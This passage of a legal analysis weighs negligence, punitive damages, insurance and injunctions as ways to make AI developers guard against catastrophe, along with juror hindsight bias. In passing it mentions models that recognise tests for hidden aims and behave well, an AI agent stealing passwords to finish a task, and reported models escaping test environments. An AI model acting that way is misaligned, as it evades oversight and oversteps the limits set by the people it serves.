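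Suppose that screening a unit of blood and replacing rejected donors cost $25, that screening stopped half the infected blood, and that infection was always fatal. If each death is valued at $14.2 million, screening breaks even when the risk of infection is about 1 in 280,000 per unit. At the blood banks' figure of one in a million, screening would have averted about $7 in expected harm per unit, so refusing to screen was reasonable. If the risk was 1 in 10,000, screening would have averted $710 per unit, and refusing was clearly negligent.

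Nearly every state protected blood banks from strict liability, so infected patients had to prove negligence, and courts disagreed about how much the industry's custom should count. In *Osborn v. Irwin Memorial Blood Bank* (1992), a baby had caught HIV during heart surgery in San Francisco in February 1983. A California appeals court held that the blood bank could not be negligent for omitting a test that no other blood bank was using. In *United Blood Services v. Quintana*, decided the same year, Colorado's Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the first jury had not heard experts who thought the whole industry's practice was deficient. The second jury awarded the patient over $8 million.

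The New Jersey Supreme Court went further in *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996), upholding a verdict against the blood banks' trade association, which had advised its members against the hepatitis test. An organization that writes safety standards for AI developers could face a similar claim if it dismissed a danger too quickly.

The blood banks were right that a shortage of blood also kills people. But they treated a lack of confirmed cases as evidence that the risk was tiny, even though the illness took years to appear. An AI developer could make the same mistake if a model's harm were delayed, for instance because an attacker needed a year of laboratory work after getting the model's help.

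### Two AI safeguards compared with the eye test

The eye test was easy for a court to require because the judges believed it was cheap, harmless and definitive. The probability of glaucoma was also agreed, and there was an effective treatment. The table compares the test with two precautions an AI developer might skip: running a filter it has already built to block requests for help with biological weapons, and testing a new model for hidden aims.

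| Feature | Eye test, as the court saw it | Running an existing filter | Testing for hidden aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | Yes | Fairly | Yes, unless a false alarm delays the model |
| Harmless | Yes | Mostly, but it blocks some legitimate biologists | Yes, with the same exception |
| Definitive | Yes | No, because attackers can sometimes get around it | No, because a model may recognize the test |
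| Probability agreed | Yes | No | No |
| Remedy known | Yes | Yes, refuse the request | Only withholding the model |

The filter is the closer match. Suppose running it costs $10 million a year in computing and $20 million in blocked work by legitimate users. Against an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, it is worth running if it lowers the yearly risk by about 1 in 47,000. A plaintiff would still need evidence of a reduction that large, but under *Helling* a company could not defend itself by arguing that other companies left their filters off.

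The test for hidden aims looks more like the test the eye doctors skipped, since both are meant to find a rare, hidden condition before it does permanent damage. Its weakness is accuracy. Suppose it catches 18% of dangerous models, because most of them detect the test and behave well, and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. If one model in 1,000 is dangerous, the test produces about 55 false alarms for each dangerous model it catches.

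That would be a poor result for an eye clinic, but it may be acceptable for a developer because L is so large. Assume that the test costs $1 million, that a false alarm costs $100 million in delay, and that a dangerous model has a 10% chance of causing a $200 billion catastrophe unless the developer withholds it. The expected cost per model is about $2 million, and the test averts $3.6 million in expected loss. If only one model in 10,000 is dangerous, the test averts $360,000, which is less than its cost, so the formula no longer requires it. The Washington court did not need this calculation because it thought the eye test was nearly perfect and almost free. A court considering the developer's test would need it, and would first have to decide how common dangerous models are.

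## Counting a catastrophe that has not happened

A developer that causes a $200 billion catastrophe may go bankrupt long before it has paid for all the damage. It can't lose more than it owns, so any harm beyond that amount costs it nothing. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. After an extinction, it would pay nothing. The threat of liability can therefore make a developer careful about the worst outcomes only if someone counts the danger before they happen, for instance when a smaller accident comes to court.

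### Developers that could not pay

Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. Both carry a 1% risk of disaster, but the disaster would do $1 trillion in damage with one release and $5 trillion with the other. The more dangerous release is also more profitable. Suppose the developer has $500 billion and the more dangerous release would earn it an extra $1 billion. Under strict liability it expects to lose $5 billion either way (1% of everything it has), so it chooses the more dangerous release for the extra profit, which adds $40 billion to the expected damage.

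Under negligence, a developer that persuades a jury it took reasonable care pays nothing, and Ramakrishnan argues that this gives it a reason to choose the safer release. On the figures above, the safer release is worth choosing if it lowers the chance of losing in court by at least 20 percentage points. He adds that a company's lawyers could tell its executives that thorough testing offers some protection against bankruptcy, which they couldn't honestly say under strict liability.

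The argument is weaker in his other example, where the developer has $5 billion and could cause $200 billion in damage. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence gives this developer a significant incentive to adopt both the advanced and the comprehensive safety regimes. The table adds the cost of each regime to the damages the developer can expect to pay, which never exceed $5 billion per catastrophe. It assumes courts make no mistakes.

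| Safety regime | Total under strict liability | Total if courts require the advanced regime | Total if courts require the comprehensive regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $60 million | $60 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $75 million | $50 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $205 million | $200 million | $200 million |

Under strict liability, the developer saves the most money by stopping at the basic regime. If courts require the advanced regime, the developer adopts it, so negligence works better in that case. But the Hand formula requires the comprehensive regime, and if a court enforces that, the developer goes back to the basic one, because being careless costs it $60 million and being careful costs $200 million. The court would therefore get more safety by requiring only the advanced regime. The developer would have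 to be worth more than $30 billion before the comprehensive regime became its cheapest option. The largest AI companies are worth far more than that, but they could also cause far more than $200 billion in damage.

### A victim of something smaller

Suppose a developer omits a safeguard that costs $1 million. The safeguard would have removed a 5% chance of a $10 million injury to a user, an expected loss of $0.5 million. It would also have removed a 0.01% chance of a $200 billion catastrophe, an expected loss of $20 million. The user is injured and sues, but the catastrophe doesn't happen.

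If the court counts only injuries like the plaintiff's, the safeguard cost twice what it was worth, so the developer took reasonable care without it. Counting the catastrophe as well makes the safeguard worth about twenty times its cost, and omitting it a breach.

The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of American tort law that many courts follow, supports the second approach. Under its section on negligence, courts should consider how likely harm is, how severe "any harm" might be, and how burdensome precautions are. Zipursky (2009) notes that the word "foreseeable" occurs twice in this section. The section does not single out the plaintiff's own kind of injury. Porat (2011), in *Misalignments in Tort Law*, argues that courts should, and mostly do, count every foreseeable risk when they set the standard of care, unless they have a special policy reason not to. Green and Gilead (2012),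 in *Maligned Misalignments*, reject much of Porat's article but agree with him on this point.

It is less clear whether courts count harm that they would never compensate. Porat considers a precaution that costs 7 and averts 10 in expected harm, half of it emotional distress for which the victims can't recover. He isn't sure whether a court would find it negligent to skip the precaution. The catastrophe raises the same doubt, since most of its victims could never collect. Geistfeld's *The Principle of Misalignment* (2011) helps the user here, because it treats what a defendant must guard against and what it must pay for as separate questions. Its main example is wrongful death, where the usual damages fall far short of the harm people must take care to avoid.

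### Harm within the risk

A user who proves breach can still lose. Under another section of the Restatement, a defendant pays only for harm that results from the risks that made its conduct wrongful. In the Restatement's example, a hunter hands a loaded gun to a child, who drops it and breaks her toe. The hunter was careless because the child might have shot someone, so he doesn't have to pay for the toe. A developer would argue that the user's injury, like the broken toe, didn't result from the risk that made its conduct careless, which was the risk of catastrophe.

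Porat thinks this limit is a mistake, or at least that courts often misapply it. He imagines a factory with 100 employees, five of them disabled, and a staircase without railings. Railings would cost 80 and would avert expected harm of 60 to the disabled employees and 30 to the others. Neither figure alone justifies the railings, but the total of 90 does. If an able-bodied employee falls, Porat expects courts to reject his claim, reasoning that only the danger to his disabled colleagues made the employer negligent. But the danger to him was part of the reason for requiring railings. Rejecting his claim also leaves the disabled employees less safe, because an employer that has to compensate only them expects to pay 60, which is less than the 80 it would spend on railings.

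The user has a harder case than the able-bodied employee because the catastrophe alone justifies the safeguard, without counting her $0.5 million risk. Porat would probably still let her recover, since he would make the hunter pay for the injured toe if dropping the gun was foreseeable. Green and Gilead probably wouldn't, because they would limit liability to harm from unreasonable risks, and a $0.5 million risk that costs $1 million to remove looks reasonable on its own. They think this limit is fairer and gives people better incentives. Coleman, in *Mistakes, Misunderstandings, and Misalignments*, denies that Porat has found a problem at all, arguing that tort law has its own standard for how its parts should fit together.

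The user would do better in a court that follows the Second Restatement. Porat notes that the limit was new in the Third Restatement, whose reporter acknowledged that the Second was consistent with liability for all the risks a defendant created.

The plaintiff's chances also depend on how broadly the court describes the risk. Suppose the missing safeguard was a filter, and the model told someone how to poison her. Even if the filter was mainly meant to stop terrorists from making biological weapons, a court could fairly treat both dangers as the same risk, that the model helps people kill, because courts usually care more about the type of harm than its extent. But if the safeguard was a test for hidden aims in the model, and the user followed bad medical advice, the two dangers have little in common except that both involve the same software.

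Counting the catastrophe toward breach lets an ordinary victim win her case, but it may not change the developer's behavior much, because she still collects only for her own injury. The developer expects to pay $0.5 million for injuries like hers, and a 0.01% chance of losing its $5 billion in a catastrophe adds another $0.5 million. The total equals the cost of the safeguard, so the developer has no financial reason to install it or to skip it, although the safeguard is worth $20.5 million to everyone else.

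### The chatbot suits

Courts may face this question in the suits over deaths that followed conversations with chatbots. Besides *Raine v. OpenAI*, Ramakrishnan lists several complaints that accuse OpenAI of rushing its GPT-4o model to market. Some allege that the company moved the launch up to beat a Google release by one day. First County Bank's complaint also alleges that Microsoft approved the launch knowing OpenAI had cut the safety testing short.

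A plaintiff could argue that a week of testing was unreasonably short, partly because longer testing might have exposed catastrophic dangers. OpenAI could answer that a company can test how a model responds to a suicidal teenager without also testing whether it can design a virus, and that only the first kind of test could have helped the plaintiff. A court that weighs each precaution separately would probably accept this answer.

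The plaintiff also has to prove causation by showing that more testing would have prevented the death, and OpenAI replied in *Raine* that the boy already had a mental illness. Ramakrishnan expects judges to be flexible about causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain type of accident more likely, and "a mishap of that very sort" happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. A plaintiff who relied on the risk of a pandemic to prove breach couldn't use this inference to prove that the breach caused a suicide.

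These plaintiffs probably don't need to rely on the risk of catastrophe. If another month of testing would have cost OpenAI $100 million in delay, it would have been justified if it saved eight lives, valued at $14.2 million each. Arguing about human extinction would add little to that calculation and might prejudice the jury. The catastrophe matters more when the ordinary injuries are too small or too rare to justify the safeguard.

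### Damages for a near miss

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes punitive damages for near misses to make up for what ordinary damages leave out.

To make the developer face the whole danger in advance, the extra award has to allow for the chance that no smaller accident ever happens. If p is the probability of the catastrophe, L the loss and q the probability of the smaller accident, the award D should be

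D = (p × L) / q.

For the user with the $10 million injury, this is $20 million divided by 5%, or $400 million. If the smaller accident had a probability of only 0.1%, the award would have to be $20 billion, four times what the developer owns. So the method works only if small accidents are much more common than large ones. Weil accepts that it wouldn't work well if AI companies expected few warnings before a disaster.

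Punitive damages also require a successful ordinary claim, so if the rule about harm within the risk defeats the user's claim, she gets no punitive damages either. Under strict liability, which Weil also favors, she wouldn't have to prove breach. But that might not solve this problem, because strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities normally covers only the kind of harm that makes the activity so dangerous.

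Weil acknowledges that the law would have to change considerably. Courts now award punitive damages for malice or recklessness, not for ordinary carelessness, and no precedent bases them on a danger that never materialized. Weil thinks judges have the power to make both changes but legislatures are more likely to do so. A legislature could announce the rule before the first accident, whereas a court has to wait for a case. The legislature could also require developers to buy insurance for both training and releasing a model, with more coverage for more dangerous abilities, and put part of the punitive damages into a fund for AI safety.

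### Constitutional limits

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, objects that this use of punitive damages has no precedent and may violate the Due Process Clause. The Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be constitutional. This would cause trouble for Weil, because the $400 million award in the example is 40 times the user's $10 million.

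The older decision in *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993) gives more support for counting harm that did not occur. The Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm if it had succeeded. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court explained that the potential harm at issue in such cases was harm to the plaintiff.

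*Philip Morris* also held that a jury may not punish a defendant directly for injuring people who aren't part of the lawsuit. As Porat notes, the jury may still consider actual harm to those people as evidence that the conduct endangered the public and was therefore especially blameworthy. Almost everyone threatened by a catastrophe would be outside the lawsuit. In Weil's example of the clinical trial that injures 100 people, the extra damages for the possible $1 trillion catastrophe are $2 billion. If that catastrophe would have hurt all 330 million Americans equally, the 100 plaintiffs' share of the $2 billion would be about $600.

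These limits may matter less than they seem, because a much smaller award can still change the developer's decision. Suppose a court gives the user nine times her damages, or $90 million. The developer then expects to pay an extra $4.5 million, for a total of $5.5 million, so it buys the $1 million safeguard. It would not buy one that cost $10 million, although the Hand formula would require it. A legislature might close some of the remaining gap by setting large civil fines for exposing the public to a catastrophe. Courts compare punitive damages with the fines for similar conduct, so a large fine would also make a large award easier to defend.

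### Weak links and erratic juries

Trout's three other objections would remain even if the Supreme Court changed its mind. One is that accidents related to a catastrophe may be hard to find. In reply, Weil proposes awarding the extra damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the smaller harm would also have reduced the larger risk. If the best way to stop a chatbot from encouraging suicide is to watch for signs of distress, the extra damages should be zero, because watching for distress does nothing to prevent engineered viruses. The extra damages are easier to justify when an AI agent steals passwords to finish a task, because the training that stops it might also make a more capable agent safer.

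The same reply addresses a danger Weil recognizes, that companies will remove the warning signs without reducing the catastrophic risk. A developer could, for example, train its model not to steal passwords, but only in situations that tend to attract attention. If courts can't tell this kind of fix from a real one, the damages will reward it.

Trout also expects juries' estimates to be improvised and erratic. For Weil's $1 trillion catastrophe, the nine experts' differing estimates would support extra damages of anywhere from $100 million to $26 billion. If errors in both directions canceled out, a developer with unlimited money might still respond to the average award, but erratic awards weaken the threat to a developer with limited assets. If half of all juries awarded $100 million and half awarded $26 billion, the average award would be about $13 billion, but a developer with $5 billion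 would pay only about $2.6 billion on average.

Finally, Trout thinks punitive damages would send developers a noisy signal. A company that loses $2 billion learns that a jury considered it dangerous, but not necessarily what to fix, and it may spend more on lawyers than on safety. This seems to be his most practical objection. Compulsory insurance would help, since an insurer could tell the developer before any accident which safeguards would lower its premium.

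### Charging developers in advance

Trout proposes that the government charge developers of the largest models a fee for each training run and promise to cover disasters too large for private insurance. A fee matching a 0.01% risk of a $200 billion loss would be $20 million. A developer with $5 billion could pay that, so its limited assets would no longer shield it from bearing the full expected loss. The fee would make it careful even about extinction, after which the government couldn't compensate anyone either.

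The government would estimate the risk by surveying experts, including the developers, using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. The method rewards answers that are more common than respondents predicted. If respondents expect 10% of the others to put the risk at 1%, but 30% do, everyone who gave that answer earns a bonus. In theory, respondents do best by answering honestly as long as they believe most others will. Developers would still want to understate the risk to lower their fees, so Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answers when setting its fee.

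Trout criticizes the fees that American nuclear plants paid for government coverage for depending on a plant's power output, which gave its operator no reason to be more careful once the plant was built. His own fee could have a similar flaw, since he recommends basing it on the computing power used in training. A $1 million safeguard could lower the fee only if the survey covered each developer's safeguards. He acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

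*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) takes the nuclear industry as a model for sharing the cost of a disaster. Under the Price-Anderson Act, ordinary insurers cover about the first $500 million of damage from a nuclear accident, the industry covers the next $13 billion or so, and the government covers the rest. If AI developers had the same arrangement, the government would pay over 93% of a $200 billion loss. Victims would be much better off than if they had to sue a bankrupt company, but developers would have little reason to prevent the largest disasters unless they also paid for the government's share.

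Insurance can also make ordinary accidents more expensive to compensate. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld (2026) notes that many victims already have health insurance, so a developer's policy often covers the same injuries as the victims' own policies. Strict liability would create much more of this duplication, and customers would pay for it through higher prices. Geistfeld concludes that strict liability could leave the people it is meant to protect worse off, even if it made AI safer. This is a good reason to be careful about strict liability for common injuries, but a weaker one for a catastrophe, where losses would exceed what most people's own policies could cover.

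### Suing before anyone is hurt

Four nonprofit groups have asked a court to act before an accident happens. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want an order that stops the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). Such an order would avoid the problem of bankruptcy because it would not depend on anyone's ability to pay.

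The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law rather than negligence, and argues that the companies' conduct is also a public nuisance. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the complaint calls unlawful, including building AI that improves itself and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control. California courts often judge whether a practice is unfair to consumers by weighing its usefulness against its harm. This test is close to the Hand formula, so the judge may have to do a similar balancing.

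The plaintiffs still have to show that the companies have already harmed them. Swenson reports that they claim to have diverted resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, which gives this part of the suit some support.

Much of the complaint consists of the companies' own warnings. It cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who estimates a 25% chance of AI's future going "really, really badly". That figure is a P, but the court needs a ΔP. Suppose stopping the five companies would cost $10 trillion in lost benefits. If L is $114 quadrillion, the order breaks even when it lowers the chance of extinction by about 1 in 11,000. That is tiny compared with 25%, even if only some of the bad futures Amodei has in mind involve extinction. But other developers, some of them outside the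 United States, would carry on, and they might be more careless. The judge would have to decide whether the order would reduce the danger at all, which Amodei's estimate doesn't address.

These plaintiffs have better evidence than the people who sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, who could not point to any past harm from the black holes they feared. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the complaint describes models escaping from test environments and attacking government websites on their own. Incidents like these make the danger less speculative. They may also support a narrower order with a much smaller B, such as one requiring better containment during tests.

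Some states are asking for narrower orders. Florida sued OpenAI in June over harm to ChatGPT's users. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, the state alleges that the company disregarded safety warnings. In September the state requested an order that would let OpenAI build new models only under outside supervision. Claims Journal reports that OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The judge had not ruled by mid-November. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October, seeking penalties and an order against self-improving AI unless the company can ensure that the AI shares human values. In all these cases, the states allege injuries that have already happened and ask for protection against larger harm.

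Negligence law might also apply to the decision to build or release a model, but only after someone gets hurt. Weil has argued that courts applying negligence look for missing precautions and can't find a company negligent for a dangerous activity it carries out carefully. Ramakrishnan disagrees, citing *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. By the same reasoning, a jury could find that a developer should not have released a model at all.

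### What experts expect to work

*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a survey by the research organization RAND of 24 American experts in AI technology and policy. The survey asked which legal measures would lead developers to reduce the risk of a catastrophe. It used the Delphi method, in which people answer the same questions over several rounds. The experts considered 11 kinds of measure in three rounds during January and February 2025.

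They were not optimistic about most of the measures, and by the end they were more doubtful that most were feasible. They thought the most promising were incentives for finding and disclosing risks, and voluntary safety standards. They thought the least promising were mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on who may develop AI. They also thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years.

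The experts were judging whether each measure was desirable and feasible as well as how it might affect developers, so the low rating for mandatory measures doesn't show that they wouldn't work. A strict rule can be effective but impossible to pass. The study is also a small opinion survey, conducted before the *Raine* complaint, Florida's suit and the attempt to stop development altogether.

The preference for finding and disclosing risks points to a weakness in Weil's plan. A near miss can lead to punitive damages only if people outside the company learn about it and can show what it revealed. The prospect of a $2 billion award would add to developers' existing reluctance to investigate. Romanosky and colleagues suggest legal protection for researchers who look for dangers, and a legislature could extend the idea by reducing punitive damages for developers that promptly report their near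 misses. The reduction would have to be large, because a developer that says nothing may never pay.

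## How jurors and judges weigh small risks of severe harm

A court has to decide how likely a catastrophe looked when the developer skipped the precaution, whether the catastrophe has happened or the plaintiff only fears it. In most American negligence trials, jurors make that decision, and few of them have ever had to estimate a rare risk. Psychologists have tested how well people do this, and some experiments gave participants the Hand formula with nearly all the numbers filled in.

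### The drawbridge experiment

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked 76 Stanford undergraduates about an imaginary drawbridge in Duluth. The city left it unattended in winter, when the river usually froze. If ice or a loose boat got stuck underneath, the river could flood and do about $1 million in damage. An operator who could raise the bridge in time would cost $100,000 a winter. The researchers told the students that the city therefore needed an operator if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%.

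The students all heard the same six witnesses testify for about half an hour. Some acted as a city committee deciding whether to hire the operator. The others acted as jurors after a flood had damaged a bakery, and decided whether the city should have hired the operator. The judge told the jurors to use only the information the city had at the time. Only 24% of the committee members would have hired the operator, but 57% of the jurors held the city liable for not doing so.

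The jurors gave higher estimates of the yearly risk than the committee members did. This is hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more foreseeable once it has happened. One witness had testified that the river reached dangerous levels in only five of the past 60 years, or about 8%, and never rose as high as the new bridge. The committee's view that the risk was below 10% therefore seems at least as reasonable as the jurors'.

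Kamin and Rachlinski mention another possible explanation, that the committee members were too complacent because people underestimate events that have not happened yet. Whichever group was wrong, a city that made the choice most people favored beforehand would probably have lost in court afterwards.

### A railroad before and after a derailment

Hastie and Viscusi, in *What Juries Can't Do Well*, gave a similar problem to 277 citizens and 95 state judges. Federal safety officials had ordered a railroad to stop using a section of track until it made repairs. Some participants decided whether the railroad could keep running trains in the meantime. Others learned that a train had derailed and polluted a river, and decided whether the railroad should pay punitive damages for recklessness. Among citizens, 33% of the first group and 67% of the second decided against the railroad. The difference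 was smaller among judges, at 15% and 25%. Hastie and Viscusi concluded that judges should make such decisions instead of jurors.

Lempert obtained the materials and reports in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards* (1999) that the two groups had received different facts. Only the people deciding beforehand read that most derailments do little damage and that a train usually had at most one car of detergent, the cargo that could poison the river. Only the people deciding afterwards learned that the railroad had already lost on negligence. These differences could explain some or all of the gap. Lempert also notes that Exxon helped pay for the research while it was facing a $5 billion punitive award over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, though he vouches for Hastie's integrity.

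Half of the citizens had answered as ordinary citizens, not as jurors. Lempert separates the two groups.

| Participants | Against the railroad, before and after | Estimated chance of a serious accident, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens acting as jurors | 37% and 59% | 37% and 56% |
| Citizens answering as themselves | 29% and 75% | 32% and 63% |
| Judges | 15% and 25% | 20% and 36% |

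The judges' estimates of the risk rose by 16 percentage points, nearly as much as the mock jurors', which rose by 19. But the judges were more favorable to the railroad from the start. They were all attending a law and economics program, which may attract judges who sympathize with business.

Knowing about the accident multiplied the estimates by between 1.5 and 2. If jurors inflated the probability of an AI catastrophe by the same factor, the effect would resemble a disproportion multiplier of up to 2. Suppose the risks in Ramakrishnan's example are ten times smaller than he assumes, so that the comprehensive regime reduces the risk by 0.04 percentage points more than the advanced one does. Doubling that to 0.08 would put it above the break-even figure of 0.075, and the jurors would wrongly find a breach. If the risks were a hundred times smaller, the doubled figure would still be below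 break-even. But a risk of 1 in 10,000 has room to grow tenfold, unlike the risks of 20% or more that participants in this experiment started from, and none of these experiments measured how much hindsight would inflate such a small risk.

### When the outcome is good evidence

Some apparent hindsight bias may be sound reasoning. Lempert notes that estimates of the risk of launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in cold weather were probably far more accurate after it exploded. An accident can also show that its cause was obvious enough for an expert organization to have noticed. *Hindsight Evidence* criticizes courts for lacking a systematic way to use outcomes as evidence of the earlier risk.

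An outcome should change an estimate more when the estimate was more uncertain. Suppose a juror thinks the yearly risk of a flood at the drawbridge is equally likely to be 5% or 15%, for an average of 10%. After a flood, the higher figure becomes three times as likely as the lower one, and the average rises only to 12.5%. For the nine experts who disagree about an AI catastrophe, the average rises from 2.6% to about 17% once the catastrophe happens. A juror who reasoned perfectly would therefore conclude that the risk had been almost seven times what a careful developer could have estimated. The juror is legally supposed to ignore this conclusion even though it is correct, which may be harder than correcting a mistake.

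In *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, Kneer and Skoczeń argue that the outcome effect is mostly a mistake. In one of their stories, Ms. Russel, a strawberry farmer, spends money on new kitchens for her workers instead of flood barriers. People who read that a flood then killed a worker and his two children rated the flood as more likely, and Ms. Russel as more negligent, than people who read that no flood came. When other participants compared two farmers side by side, one lucky and one unlucky, about 80% gave both nearly the same probability of a flood. Kneer and Skoczeń infer that people don't really think the outcome should matter. This doesn't quite follow. If two farms face the same danger, a flood at one is evidence about the risk at both, so a juror could reasonably raise both estimates equally.

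Lempert suggests that good statistics might protect jurors from hindsight bias. He imagines a vaccine that doctors have given 20 million times, with one serious reaction in every 50,000 doses. Jurors who heard that figure might keep relying on it even with someone who had suffered the reaction in front of them. An AI developer would have no such record to show jurors.

### How severity affects blame

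In 2000, the psychologist and law professor Jennifer Robbennolt combined the results of many earlier experiments. She found that people hold someone more responsible for an accident when its consequences are severe, although the average effect is small. *Negligence, Outcomes and Moral Judgments* reports two later experiments, with 343 and 341 participants, that varied a driver's carelessness and bad luck. Her carelessness strongly affected how much people blamed her, but the outcome had only a slight effect.

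Outcomes have a larger effect on punishment. In the experiment with Ms. Russel, the deaths made people want to punish her more, and about two-thirds of that increase was independent of how likely they thought the flood was or how negligent they thought she was. The scale of an AI catastrophe might therefore affect punitive damages more than the finding of breach.

Under the Hand formula, severity should also matter, but in proportion to the loss. Hastie and Viscusi told some citizens that the derailment had caused $240,000 in damage and others that it had caused $24 million. In the first group, 66% voted to punish the railroad, and in the second, 68% did. The repairs would have cost $2.3 million, almost ten times the lower damage figure, even if the accident was certain. Lempert replies that jurors may have thought the railroad was lucky that the damage was so small. His point is fair, because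 the formula uses the loss the railroad should have expected.

The result still resembles the survey in which people offered about the same amount of money to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000. If jurors are equally insensitive to the number of human victims, a plaintiff would gain little by proving that a missing safeguard endangered 10 million people instead of 100,000, even though the break-even probability under the formula would be a hundred times smaller.

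### How much weight probability gets

Jaeger, in *The Hand Formula's Unequal Inputs*, gave 1,046 people simple negligence cases that stated the burden, the probability and the loss in plain language. Across five experiments, participants judged defendants more harshly when the precaution cost less than the expected loss, as the formula requires. But the probability influenced their judgments more than it should under the formula, even when they knew the result of the cost-benefit calculation.

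A 10% chance of losing $2 million and a one-in-a-million chance of losing $200 billion have the same expected loss of $200,000. Based on Jaeger's findings, people would probably judge the defendant who risked the smaller loss more harshly. That would help an AI developer, provided the jurors believed its low estimate of the probability.

Fear can have the opposite effect. In an experiment that Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee published in 2001, the typical participant would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. To avoid a painful electric shock, the typical participant would pay $7 when the chance was 1% and $10 when it was 99%, less than twice as much for a risk 99 times as high. Sunstein calls this "probability neglect". In a paper on fear and terrorism, he writes that he had a miserable night before a flight about a week after the September 11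 attacks, although he believed the danger was very low.

These findings may conflict less than they seem to, because Jaeger's participants read short, dry descriptions, while people could easily imagine feeling the shock. Jurors who had just lived through an engineered pandemic would probably respond more like the participants in the shock study.

People also place a special value on removing a risk entirely. Hastie and Viscusi cite a study in which consumers valued cutting the risk of injury from a household chemical from 5 in 10,000 to zero more than cutting it from 15 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000, even though the second cut prevents twice as many injuries. Lempert thinks this preference is sensible, since people can stop worrying about a risk that no longer exists. But it could be unfair to an AI developer. Cutting the risk of catastrophe from 2% to 0.1% removes 95% of the danger, yet jurors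 might give the developer little credit because some danger remained.

### Errors before a catastrophe

People often worry too little about a rare harm before it has happened. The psychologist Ralph Hertwig and colleagues showed in 2004 that people who learn the odds from experience, instead of reading them, tend to give rare outcomes too little weight. This is partly because they may never see the rare outcome. If something goes wrong 1% of the time, someone who tries it 20 times has an 82% chance of never seeing it go wrong. Hastie and Viscusi add that people exaggerate small risks that somebody has pointed out to them but tend to ignore those nobody has identified.

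Developers are likely to underestimate the risk of a catastrophe when they choose their precautions, while jurors judging those choices after a catastrophe are likely to overestimate how probable it was. Kamin and Rachlinski expect hindsight bias to make companies spend too much on safety. But a developer that underestimates the risk of a catastrophe also underestimates its chance of facing a trial. For example, a developer might underestimate the risk tenfold, while hindsight bias raises its chance of being held liable after a catastrophe from 24% to 57%. It would then expect to pay about a quarter of the damages it would expect to pay if it knew the true risk and jurors had no hindsight bias.

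Both errors could arise in a single trial. In the example of the user who suffered a $10 million injury, the missing safeguard would have removed a 5% chance of that injury and a 0.01% chance of a $200 billion catastrophe. Because the jurors know that the injury happened and the catastrophe didn't, they may exaggerate the first risk and dismiss the second, although the expected loss from the catastrophe was 40 times as large. But if the user's lawyer describes the catastrophe vividly enough, they may be too frightened to notice that its probability was only 0.01%.

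Judges who hear requests to stop AI development, such as the one from Public Citizen and the other nonprofits, are in the same position as the city committee. If they reason as its members did, they will be slow to order precautions against something that has never happened.

### The General Motors verdict

In July 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.9 billion to people severely burned in a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu. About $4.8 billion of this was punitive damages, which Viscusi describes as the largest such award ever in a personal injury case. The jurors had seen the 1973 memo in which the company valued a life at $200,000. Geistfeld quotes one juror who explained their anger by saying, "We're just like numbers, I feel, to them". The total award later fell to $1.2 billion.

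The jurors may have objected to putting any price on lives, or they may have accepted cost-benefit analysis and objected only to the low figure the company used. They did not consider a complete analysis, according to a news report that Geistfeld cites.

In *Corporate Risk Analysis*, Viscusi (2000) asked almost 500 people eligible for jury duty to read about a car accident. They awarded punitive damages more often when the company had weighed the cost of a safety improvement against the risk, even if its analysis was sound. Awards were larger when the company used a higher value of life in its analysis, and jurors may have used that value as a starting point. MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, finds it unsurprising that people punish companies for such analyses, given the controversy over Ford's decision about the Pinto. In *Punitive Damages*, Viscusi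 (2002) again found that mock jurors punished companies for balancing risk against cost, though the amount varied with how the lawyers presented the analysis.

The law encourages this reaction to some extent. White points out in *Risk-Utility Analysis and the Learned Hand Formula* that one court praised the formula as an aid to clear thinking, while another condemned Ford for making a similar calculation about the Pinto. Under the instructions that Hastie and Viscusi used, jurors could award punitive damages for recklessness only if the defendant knew of a grave danger, and a company's own risk analysis is good evidence that it knew.

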